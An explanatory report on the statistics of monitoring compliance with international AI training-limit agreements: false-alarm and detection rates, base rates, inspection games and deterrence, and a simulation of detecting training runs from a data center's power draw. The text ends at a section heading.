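# Sensitivity and False-Alarm Rates in Monitoring Compliance with AI Agreements

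## The two errors in monitoring an AI agreement

States that agree to limit or disclose their development of artificial intelligence would need to check on each other. Most proposals for doing so rely in part on measurements at data centers, which house the computers that companies use to develop and run AI. Because these measurements are imperfect, a monitoring system can miss a real violation or flag a site where everyone followed the rules. The system's detection rate, or sensitivity, measures how well it avoids the first error, and its false-alarm rate measures how often it makes the second.

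*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a reference case in which the United States and China agree to ban any AI training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation, unless the state declares the run in advance and allows monitoring. Both states can keep developing AI, but each gets warning, so a rival's sudden advance is less of a surprise. AI laboratories, cloud providers and the owners of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence. In this case, the secretariat is the verifier, and whoever runs a monitored data center is the operator.

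No such agreement is in force as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of that understanding, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no limit on training runs.

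Drafts of stricter agreements exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. The tools for checking compliance are less advanced than the drafts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

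### What a verifier can measure

Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that models need, and a large training run uses thousands of them in sync. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count computing as large-scale when it occupies thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

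Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Koopmanschap and Barten equate a data center that draws 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site performs 10^25 operations in about a month. A site with ten times as many chips takes about three days, so the time a verifier has to notice a violation depends heavily on the size of the facility.

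The main difficulty is that the same chips do both jobs. A satellite image can reveal a large data center but not what the chips inside are doing. To determine that, the verifier has three main signals.

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that each step of training has a phase of heavy computation, followed by one in which the chips exchange results and draw less power. This cycle repeats about once a second. During inference, requests join and leave the queue of work at every step, so the power fluctuates without a regular cycle. Total energy use also gives a rough estimate of how much computation a site has done, though Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

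Chip telemetry consists of the chips' own readings and logs, such as how busy each chip is and how much memory it uses. It can reveal the most about what the chips ran, but it is hard to trust because the operator physically controls the hardware that produces it. A power meter clamped to an incoming cable avoids this problem if the verifier can protect the meter from tampering.

Network traffic, the data that chips send to one another, can expose a mismatch between the work an operator declared and the work the chips performed. Baker and colleagues envisage devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept this traffic and analyze it confidentially.

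None of the three signals is direct evidence of a violation. If a power meter picks up a steady one-second beat at a site that has declared only inference, the verifier still has to infer that the beat comes from training, that the training run exceeds the reference agreement's compute limit, and that nobody declared it. Each of these inferences can be wrong. Kimpson and colleagues point out that their method detects a periodic schedule, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it. Even actual training may be allowed. The data center in their simulation runs several small training jobs in the background, along with some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Small jobs of this kind would not need to be declared under the reference agreement. Legitimate activity that produces the same signal as a violation is called a *confounder*.

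No sensor setting can prevent a miss if a state runs its training in a data center that the verifier doesn't know about, because that site has no meters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for such sites to become intractable as the computation needed for a violation falls. The error rates discussed here apply only to known sites.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A monitoring system reduces each stretch of recorded signal, called a *window*, to a single score. A high score means the window resembles training. The verifier picks a *threshold*, and any score above it raises an alarm.

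Kimpson and colleagues treat the decision as a test between two hypotheses. Either the site is running its declared work, or a training run has replaced declared inference. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised while the site is running its declared work, and a *missed violation* is a training run that raises no alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant cases that raise an alarm, and the *detection rate* is the share of violations that do. A system with a 90% detection rate therefore misses one violation in ten.

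Sensitivity trades off against false alarms because the scores of violating and compliant windows overlap. A busy inference site sometimes looks a little like training, and a training run sometimes looks irregular. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose compliant windows' scores follow a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Violating windows' scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centered on 2 for sensor A and on 4 for sensor B, which separates the two better.

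| Threshold | False-alarm rate, either sensor | Detection rate, sensor A | Detection rate, sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |

Raising sensor A's threshold from 1 to 2 removes most of the false alarms but also lowers the detection rate from 84% to 50%. No threshold gives sensor A both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

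The receiver operating characteristic, or *ROC curve*, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold so high that nothing raises an alarm, where both rates are zero, to one so low that everything does, where both are 100%. A worthless sensor's curve is the straight diagonal between those ends, because its alarms are equally likely with or without a violation. A good sensor's curve bows towards the corner where the detection rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

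Changing the threshold moves the verifier along the same curve, while switching from sensor A to sensor B moves the curve itself. At a threshold of 2, the switch raises detection from 50% to 98% and leaves the false-alarm rate at 2.3%. When two governments negotiate over a threshold, they can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but spending money on better measurement can reduce both.

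A verifier can also shift the curve without better hardware, by using a better method to score the same data. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that this improvement has a limit, because for any given data and false-alarm rate there is a highest detection rate that any test can reach. To exceed it, the verifier needs more data. Averaging four independent windows from sensor A halves the spread of its scores, which leaves the two bell curves as far apart, relative to their width, as those of sensor B. The spread doesn't halve if the windows aren't independent. If a site runs a legitimate program with a one-second cycle all day, every window will look suspicious for the same reason, and averaging them will only make the verifier more confident in the wrong conclusion.

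An operator who wants to cheat can worsen the trade-off between the two errors by disguising a training run so that its scores resemble those of innocent ones. This makes the detection rate harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate. A verifier can estimate the false-alarm rate by watching sites it has good reason to trust. It needs violations to estimate the detection rate, and in practice these are simulated or staged. A published detection rate therefore applies only to the disguises that researchers tested, and a determined state may come up with another.

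Both rates also depend on what counts as one case, and a false-alarm rate is almost meaningless without that unit. A rate of 1% per site per year would produce a false alarm at a compliant site about once a century. A rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three a day, because a day contains 288 such windows.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the reference agreement covers 1,000 data centers, and one of them hides an undeclared run. That number of sites is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would fill about 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips each, and many real sites are larger. Suppose also that the verifier has an excellent system, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per site in each review.

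The one violator will almost certainly trigger an alarm, but so will 1% of the 999 compliant sites, or about ten. The verifier therefore gets roughly eleven alarms, of which one is real. The system's *precision*, the share of alarms caused by real violations, is about 9%.

The reason is the *base rate*, the share of monitored cases that are violations before anyone looks at a signal. In this example it is one in a thousand. Writing b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

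precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

If 100 of the 1,000 sites were cheating, the same system would produce 99 true alarms and nine false ones, for a precision of 92%. The two error rates alone are therefore not enough to tell how far to trust an alarm. A successful agreement will also have a precision problem, because the more thoroughly it deters cheating, the larger the share of its alarms that are false. With no violators at all, the system would still produce ten alarms per review, all of them false.

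When violations are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. In the original example, raising detection from 99% to 100% would increase precision by about a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to around 50%. If the verifier cut false alarms by raising the threshold, and the scores followed bell curves like those above, detection would fall to about 94%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Decision theory provides a formula for the best threshold once someone has quantified both harms.

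Even with a precision of 9%, the alarms are very useful for deciding where to look next, because they narrow 1,000 sites down to eleven. Before the alarms, each site had a one in 1,000 chance of being the violator. Afterwards, a site that raised an alarm has about a one in eleven chance, and a site that raised none has only about a one in 100,000 chance.

### Alarms and accusations

An *alarm* is a signal that should start an inquiry and nothing more. An *accusation* is a formal claim, by one of the parties or by an international body, that a state violated the agreement. Daley's reference case keeps the two separate. When evidence suggests noncompliance, the secretariat requests managed access, which is an inspection with agreed limits on what the inspectors may see. The parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. In the example above, a secretariat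 that treated every alarm as an accusation would accuse about ten innocent operators along with the guilty one.

However, inquiries can also expose information that the host state would rather keep secret. An inspector who can confirm that a data center is running ordinary inference may also learn about its models or customers. Negotiators faced the same problem in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections to settle doubtful cases, but these also created opportunities for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley reads each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, since neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the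 treaty they concluded that year did not cover underground tests.

The parties to an AI agreement would face a similar judgment when they set a threshold. A low threshold burdens compliant operators, who have to open their sites and explain themselves repeatedly, and a high one burdens the state that keeps its word while its rival secretly trains a powerful model. Better sensors reduce the total number of errors, but some of both kinds will remain, so the parties have to decide who should bear each kind and how often.

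## Theory: how base rates and costs set an alarm threshold

The best alarm threshold depends on the base rate of violations and on the costs of false alarms and missed violations.

### The Bayesian rule

Suppose a verifier has scored a window and must either raise an alarm or stay quiet. Let P be the probability, given the score, that the site is in violation. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − P, and silence is a mistake with probability P. An alarm therefore has the lower expected cost when

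P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm).

Raising an alarm is justified only if the odds of a violation, P/(1 − P), exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

Bayes' theorem supplies those odds. Before the verifier sees any signal, they are b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. The signal multiplies them by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is under a violation than under compliance. Putting the two steps together, the verifier should raise an alarm when

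likelihood ratio > ((1 − b)/b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With a base rate of one in 1,000, (1 − b)/b is 999. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a signal justifies an alarm only if it is at least 999 times as probable under a violation as under compliance. At that ratio, a violation is as likely as not. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to 999/50, or about 20, and an alarm is justified once the chance of a violation reaches about 2%.

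The table uses the two invented sensors from the previous section to show what this means for error rates. It keeps the base rate at one in 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required likelihood ratio | Sensor A: false-alarm rate | Sensor A: detection rate | Sensor B: false-alarm rate | Sensor B: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.0004% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.3% | 89% |
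| 999 | 1 | 16% | 84% | 2.3% | 98% |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to ignore sensor A almost completely. The table can also be read in reverse, from a detection rate to the ratio it implies. A government that insists on a 98% detection rate from sensor B is acting as though one miss were as bad as 999 false alarms, even if it has never considered the ratio.

*Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) studies how a specialized system should decide when a task is too dangerous for it to handle. The best rule there is also a likelihood-ratio test with a threshold that depends on the two costs. Qian concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. An AI agreement with a fixed threshold written into its text would have this defect, since a missed training run probably becomes more dangerous as models become more capable.

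Qian also proves that if a detector receives only a reduced version of the facts, and a safe case and a dangerous one look identical in that version, the detector must treat them alike. For example, if a confounder leaves the same trace on a power meter as a forbidden training run, any threshold that flags the run flags the confounder just as often, so the verifier needs a different signal to separate them.

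### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

The Bayesian rule requires the parties to agree on the base rate and on the costs of false alarms and missed violations. Rival governments may find this impossible, because to settle the base rate, each would have to say how likely it thinks the other is to cheat.

The Neyman–Pearson approach does not require the verifier to estimate the base rate or how harmful each kind of error would be. The verifier fixes the highest false-alarm rate that the parties will tolerate, then uses the test with the highest detection rate at that level. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test again compares the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. The two approaches therefore rank windows by suspicion in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff.

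Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, apply the method to nuclear plants. An inspector calculates how much nuclear material a plant should contain and subtracts the amount that the instruments find. Measurement errors make the difference nonzero even at an honest plant. Avenhaus and Zamir model it as a bell curve, centered on zero if nobody has taken anything and on the stolen amount if somebody has. The detection rate is then

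D = Φ(m/s − z),

where m is the stolen amount, s is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The cutoff z is the point that a compliant plant exceeds only at the tolerated false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Sensor B has m/s = 4, which gives a detection rate of 95%, while sensor A has m/s = 2 and detects only 37%.

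A false-alarm rate is easier to negotiate than a base rate because governments can translate it into a workload. If the verifier reviews 1,000 sites every quarter, a 1% rate means about 40 unnecessary inquiries a year. The verifier can also check a false-alarm rate at trusted sites, but nobody can check an assumed base rate until the agreement has been in force for some time.

The inspected state can exploit a fixed false-alarm rate. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) describes a method for checking reactors through the antineutrinos, nearly undetectable particles, that their fuel emits. The paper caps false positives at 5% and notes that the host country can choose a physical arrangement that forces inspectors to set a high threshold to stay under the cap, which lowers the detection rate. It therefore calculates the detection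 rate for the arrangement that is worst for the inspectors. An AI operator might similarly fill its data centers with legitimate work that resembles training. The verifier would have to raise its threshold to keep false alarms at the agreed level, which would make a real training run easier to hide.

Choosing a false-alarm rate under the Neyman–Pearson approach still implies a judgment about costs. With sensor B, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the cutoff at a likelihood ratio of 3.7. The Bayesian approach would give the same cutoff if the base rate were one in 1,000 and a miss were about 270 times as costly as a false alarm, or if the base rate were one in 100 and a miss were about 27 times as costly. Two governments can therefore accept the same 1% rate for different reasons, which is the approach's main attraction for a verifier whose members cannot agree on the base rate or the relative costs.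 It would still be sensible for each government to work out privately what the 1% rate implies.

### Rare violations and repeated looks

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small office network that generates a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gives a base rate of two affected records in 100,000.

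Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records, only about two thirds of alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system far more than missed intrusions do, and doubted that real systems could achieve a low enough false-alarm rate.

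A single security officer could investigate a few alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that officer to start ignoring them if most were false. Burglars were already known to exploit this habit by defeating electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards had grown used to false ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

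The base-rate arithmetic applies less directly to AI training. An intrusion may affect ten records in a million, whereas a month-long training run occupies 8,640 consecutive five-minute windows at the same site, so the verifier can combine evidence across windows and doesn't have to recognize the run in any one of them. Axelsson's point that people stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false applies more directly. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, 1,000 compliant sites would generate 2,880 false alarms a day, and a secretariat would soon stop taking them seriously.

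Looking often creates a problem even when each look is fairly reliable. If the false-alarm rate per look is a, a compliant site gets through one look without an alarm with probability 1 − a, and through n independent looks with probability (1 − a)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^n.

If each weekly review has a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant site has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. If the verifier instead makes a separate decision every five minutes, keeping that chance down to 1% a year would require a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million per decision. These calculations overstate the chance when the decisions aren't independent. For example, a legitimate program that runs all week tends to trigger many alarms at one site rather than single alarms at many sites.

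The chance of detection also accumulates over repeated looks. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) calculates the accumulated chances of both detection and false alarm, multiplying the miss rates of successive inspections to find the chance that a violation escapes them all. At a threshold of 3, sensor A detects only 16% of violations per look and has a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. Over 13 independent weekly looks, it has an 89% chance of catching a continuing violation and a 1.7% chance of raising a false alarm at a compliant site. A verifier who plans to look often should therefore set a higher threshold for each look. Sequential tests are designed to control the accumulated error, and the simulation of power draw in the next section uses one.

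Avenhaus and Okada also show that an inspector who doesn't care when it finds a violation loses nothing by waiting until all the data are in. Timing probably matters a great deal for AI. When Avenhaus and Zamir increased the harm to the inspector from early undetected theft in a two-period model, the first-period alarm threshold fell from 3.5 to 1.8 standard deviations of measurement error. The overall false-alarm rate rose only from 15.3% to 16.9%, so in this example the inspector could act earlier with few additional false alarms.

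### Deterrence and the decision to join

The analysis so far assumes that the operator does not respond to the monitoring. But a government that knows the error rates will take them into account when it decides whether to cheat.

Let G be what a state gains from a violation and S the sanction it suffers after an alarm, with D and F as the detection and false-alarm rates. In the harshest version of the problem, every alarm leads to the sanction and a violator keeps its gain even if caught. A compliant state then expects to lose F × S, and a violator expects to end up with G − D × S. Compliance is the better choice only if −F × S > G − D × S, or

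G < (D − F) × S.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish states that comply. With a sanction of 100 and a detection rate of 90%, the verifier can deter violations that gain a state up to 89 if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only up to 60 if it is 30%. Both rates must cover the same period as the gain, so a gain over one year requires cumulative rates for that year.

The gap D − F is the height of the ROC curve above its diagonal. It is widest at a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the base rate, because lowering the threshold further raises the false-alarm rate more than the detection rate. For sensor B the widest gap is about 95 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. A verifier that cared only about deterring the largest possible gain from cheating would therefore accept 23 false alarms per 1,000 sites, compared with three under the Bayesian rule when a miss is weighted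 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

But states have to join before anyone can deter them. If V is the value of the agreement to a state that intends to comply, it will join only if V > F × S. The sanction must therefore be larger than G/(D − F) and smaller than V/F. Both conditions can hold only if

D/F > 1 + G/V.

Suppose cheating is worth 100 and the agreement is worth 10. The detection rate must then be more than 11 times the false-alarm rate. Sensor A fails at a threshold of 1, because deterrence requires a sanction above 146 and no state will join if the sanction is above 63. At a threshold of 2, any sanction between about 210 and 440 works. The higher threshold misses more violations, but it lets the parties agree on a sanction large enough to compensate. A harsher sanction can't make up for a poor ratio of detections to false alarms, because it drives away states that would have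 complied.

An inquiry that clears innocent states before anyone imposes a sanction makes both conditions easier to meet. If a compliant state loses K from a false alarm instead of bearing the full sanction, the conditions become G < D × S − F × K and V > F × K. At a threshold of 1, sensor A becomes usable if K is 20, because the compliant state then expects to lose about 3, well below the agreement's value of 10, and a sanction of 123 is enough to deter cheating. This calculation assumes that the inquiry never clears a guilty state.

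Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar conflict between deterrence and participation in a model of a two-country pause in AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can catch up. In the illustrative scenario, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start and less than six after two years. Deterring that country takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so including expected losses from false alarms would shorten the period.

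The deterrence condition is hard to apply to current AI proposals for two reasons. First, Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis stops once a violation is detected. They leave open what response would follow and what it would take for that response to deter, so the value of S is unknown. Second, the detection rate is lower than the best sensor's performance suggests. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the whole system's detection rate is roughly that of its weakest part. False alarms, however, come from every part, so if the verifier monitors three routes with separate tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant state faces a combined rate of about 3%.

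### How inspection games choose the false-alarm rate

In an arms-control agreement, the base rate of cheating depends partly on the alarm threshold, but the Bayesian rule takes it as given, like the frequency of a disease. If monitoring deters everyone, the base rate falls to zero and the likelihood ratio required for an alarm rises without limit. Under the rule, the verifier should then stop raising alarms, which would make cheating attractive again.

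Game theorists have worked on this circularity since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) begins with an inspector who decides whether to verify, using a test with a fixed false-alarm rate. If the state were certain to comply, verifying would only risk a false alarm that leaves the inspector worse off. The inspector therefore wouldn't verify, and the state would then gain by cheating. This means certain compliance is never an equilibrium, an outcome where neither side would gain by changing its own behavior. When the test is accurate enough to make violations unprofitable when the inspector verifies, both sides randomize in equilibrium, so the inspector sometimes doesn't verify and the state sometimes cheats.

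Avenhaus and Zamir calculated how often the state would cheat in one version of this game. They varied the harm an alarm does to the inspector from 10% to 90% of the harm from an undetected violation. The probability of a violation rose from 6% to 84%, while the false-alarm rate stayed between 15% and 16% and the miss rate at about 46%. The state cheated more because it knew the inspector was reluctant to raise an alarm. If this applies to AI agreements, a verifier that fears the embarrassment of false alarms will face more violations than one that fears it less, even if both have the same sensors and published error rates.

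The remedy in these models is for the inspector to commit to a procedure in advance. Avenhaus has the inspector credibly announce a false-alarm rate and then verify every time. A higher false-alarm rate means a lower alarm threshold, which raises the detection rate. Once the rate is high enough that the state does better by complying, raising it further only adds false alarms, so the inspector picks the lowest rate that still deters. Avenhaus and Okada observe that various international safeguards systems already announce their procedures beforehand.

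With sensor B, a sanction of 100 and a possible gain of 80, the lowest false-alarm rate that deters cheating is about 0.08%, or less than one false alarm per 1,000 sites. At that rate, the system detects 80% of violations and the state is indifferent between complying and cheating. Avenhaus and Zamir note that a slightly stricter test makes the state prefer to comply. A margin of safety adds fairly few false alarms in this example. Guarding against a gain of 90 instead of 80 raises the false-alarm rate to 0.35%, or between three and four per 1,000 sites.

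The commitment is uncomfortable to keep because, if the policy deters violations, nearly every alarm is false and the verifier still has to investigate. A secretariat that quietly relaxed its threshold after several years with few violations would be responding sensibly to the evidence, but it would also remove the deterrent that had kept violations rare.

The same framework applies to disguised violations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends ordinary hypothesis testing to an opponent who chooses how to cheat, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarizes the two-step solution. First, for each possible false-alarm rate, the violator picks the method that is hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test that works best against that method. Second, the two sides' incentives determine the false-alarm rate. The first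 step still uses the Neyman–Pearson approach, but the relevant detection rate is the one for the best-disguised violation.

Researchers disagree about how much attention false alarms deserve. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) model a nuclear facility that receives two surprise inspections a year, followed by a thorough inventory that is certain to reveal any violation. They expect false alarms to have very little effect and conclude that planners may ignore them when scheduling inspections. By their formula, however, the effect can be substantial when false alarms cause large losses. If each inspection catches half of all violations and there are no false alarms, the penalty must be at least half the gain from a violation that goes undetected all year. If the expected loss from false alarms at each inspection is a tenth of that gain, the penalty must be 25%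 larger. Ignoring false alarms is reasonable when technicians can easily clear up a measurement discrepancy, but harder to justify when an alarm might lead one nuclear power to accuse another.

When a quota limits inspections, each false alarm that prompts a visit leaves fewer inspections to deter later violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections and a state that can count them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the state complies for as long as any inspections remain. The model has no false alarms, but under a quota like the three or seven inspections a year discussed in the 1963 test-ban talks, a state could try to cause false alarms early in the year so that no inspections were left later.

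Detection must also come in time to be useful. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus study agreements with a critical time, after which finding a violation no longer serves the agreement's purpose. If a large data center can finish a forbidden training run in three days, a quarterly review would be nearly worthless even with a 99% detection rate. D in the deterrence condition should therefore include only alarms that arrive while the other parties can still respond.

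### Unknown base rates and unequal costs

A verifier of the first AI agreement would have no record from which to estimate a base rate. Axelsson had the same difficulty with computer intrusions and called the probabilities in his argument subjective. Qian warns that history is especially misleading about the frequency of rare disasters, and advises reducing the miss rate and limiting the damage from a miss, neither of which requires a good estimate of that frequency.

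The effect of this uncertainty depends on the sensor. Suppose the parties agree that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but one believes that one site in 100 is cheating and the other believes that one in 10,000 is. The first would set the required likelihood ratio at about 2 and the second at about 200. With sensor A, their preferred thresholds would detect 74% and 5% of violations. With sensor B, they would detect 97% and 75%. A better sensor therefore also narrows the disagreement over how to trade off the two kinds of error.

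Costs are a harder problem because the two errors hurt different parties. Any government could be wrongly suspected or deceived, but some will expect more inspections than others or have more secrets to protect. If one state thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, they will want different thresholds for sensor B. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the first state's ideal threshold produces fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 sites, and the second's produces about 23. The formula doesn't determine whose costs should count. Historical cases give some idea of how large the costs have been, but not of how to weigh one country's losses against another's.

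One way around this is to let each party judge the evidence by its own standard and then vote. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies a military coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. The number of votes needed works like an alarm threshold. Suppose each of four members would vote to act in 80% of real cases and 30% of false ones, independently of the others. If one vote is enough, the coalition acts in nearly every real case but also in 76% of false ones. If three votes are needed, it acts in 82% of real cases and 8% of false ones. If the vote must be unanimous, it acts in 41% of real cases and 1% of false ones.

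Aambø compared voting rules for a four-member coalition under a range of simulated conditions. Giving members equal votes worked best, and leaving the decision to one member worked worst. A simple majority usually produced the largest gap between justified and mistaken retaliation. This gap is D − F, which determines how large a gain a sanction can deter.

These results depend on members voting honestly and forming their views independently, as Aambø acknowledges. Allies that share intelligence will often make the same mistake, which reduces the benefit of requiring several votes. Honest voting is even less likely in an AI agreement where the suspected state has a vote. If the United States and China were the only parties and both had to approve an accusation, either could veto a finding against itself.

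## Simulation: detecting training from a data center's power draw

Operators rarely publish power measurements for a whole data center, so the error rates for a facility power meter come from simulation. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. At that rate, 200 compliant sites would produce 576 false alarms a day. The method becomes practical only when the verifier combines many windows into one decision, and even then some legitimate work looks like training.

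### Why training has a rhythm

Power draw rises and falls during training because the chips have to synchronize. Each chip calculates parameter changes from its own share of a batch of data, and none can start the next step until all of them have combined their results.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from large training runs. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle while exchanging results. Because the chips work in sync, their power dips at the same time, and the swings can reach tens of megawatts at a single site. *EasyRider* (2026) estimates that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes a recording of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, in which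 the power draw of all eight drops at regular intervals.

The rhythm can be detected from outside the building because the chips are synchronized. If the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuate independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total swing is only about 100 times that of one chip, because it grows as the square root of the number of chips.

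Inference has no comparable synchronized cycle, because the mix of requests keeps changing. A server processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates the answer piece by piece at lower power. The resulting power fluctuations spread over a wide range of frequencies, with no dominant frequency.

### What the simulation contains

Kimpson and colleagues simulate the power draw of training with a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built to study the stability of power grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each simulated run takes between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. Computation fills 55–80% of a step, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange of results. The drop in *EasyRider* is much larger, so real runs may be easier to detect than the simulated ones.

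Kimpson and colleagues add a slow drift to the pace of the main run. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating processor or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A detector designed for a constant pace will fail to track the run.

In the simulated violation, one large training run accounts for 90% of the computing load's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The compliant site has the same small jobs, but inference replaces the large run. Because both sites do some training, the detector has to pick out a dominant periodic pattern in power draw among weaker ones.

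Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it. They combined a constant load with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), slow variation as the mix of requests changes, and randomly timed bursts from prompt processing. They deliberately made the inference noisy, so it puts more power than training does into the frequencies that the detector searches, but spreads it out instead of concentrating it in a single beat.

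### How the detector finds the beat

The detector gives each 300-second power trace one score. It first cuts the trace into 36 overlapping 16-second frames. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other.

Next, the detector converts the grid into a contrast map by dividing each cell by the median of its frame and taking the natural logarithm. A cell at the median gets 0, and a cell at ten times the median gets 2.3. This keeps a general rise in power from looking like a beat.

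Finally, the detector searches for the best slowly varying path across the map. A path visits one frequency in each frame. It gains the contrast of every cell it visits and loses one point for each frequency step it moves between frames. Writing L for a cell's contrast and k for the position of its frequency on the grid, the score is

V = (1/36) × max [sum of L along the path − sum of |change in k| between frames].

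Dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without checking each one. Suppose a training run's beat has ten times the median power and drifts by one frequency step every other frame. A path that follows it scores about 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8. Inference also produces bright cells, but they are scattered, and a path that jumps between them is penalized for every jump. Kimpson and colleagues' example inference trace scores 0.73.

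No formula gives the distribution of scores at a compliant site, so Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated compliant traces and picked the threshold that 1% of them exceed, about 0.91 in the same illustration. Their main tests used 200 traces of each kind, so the 1% rate means that two compliant traces raised an alarm. With so few traces, sampling error alone could put the threshold's true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6% per window.

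### Detection rates and the minimum meter

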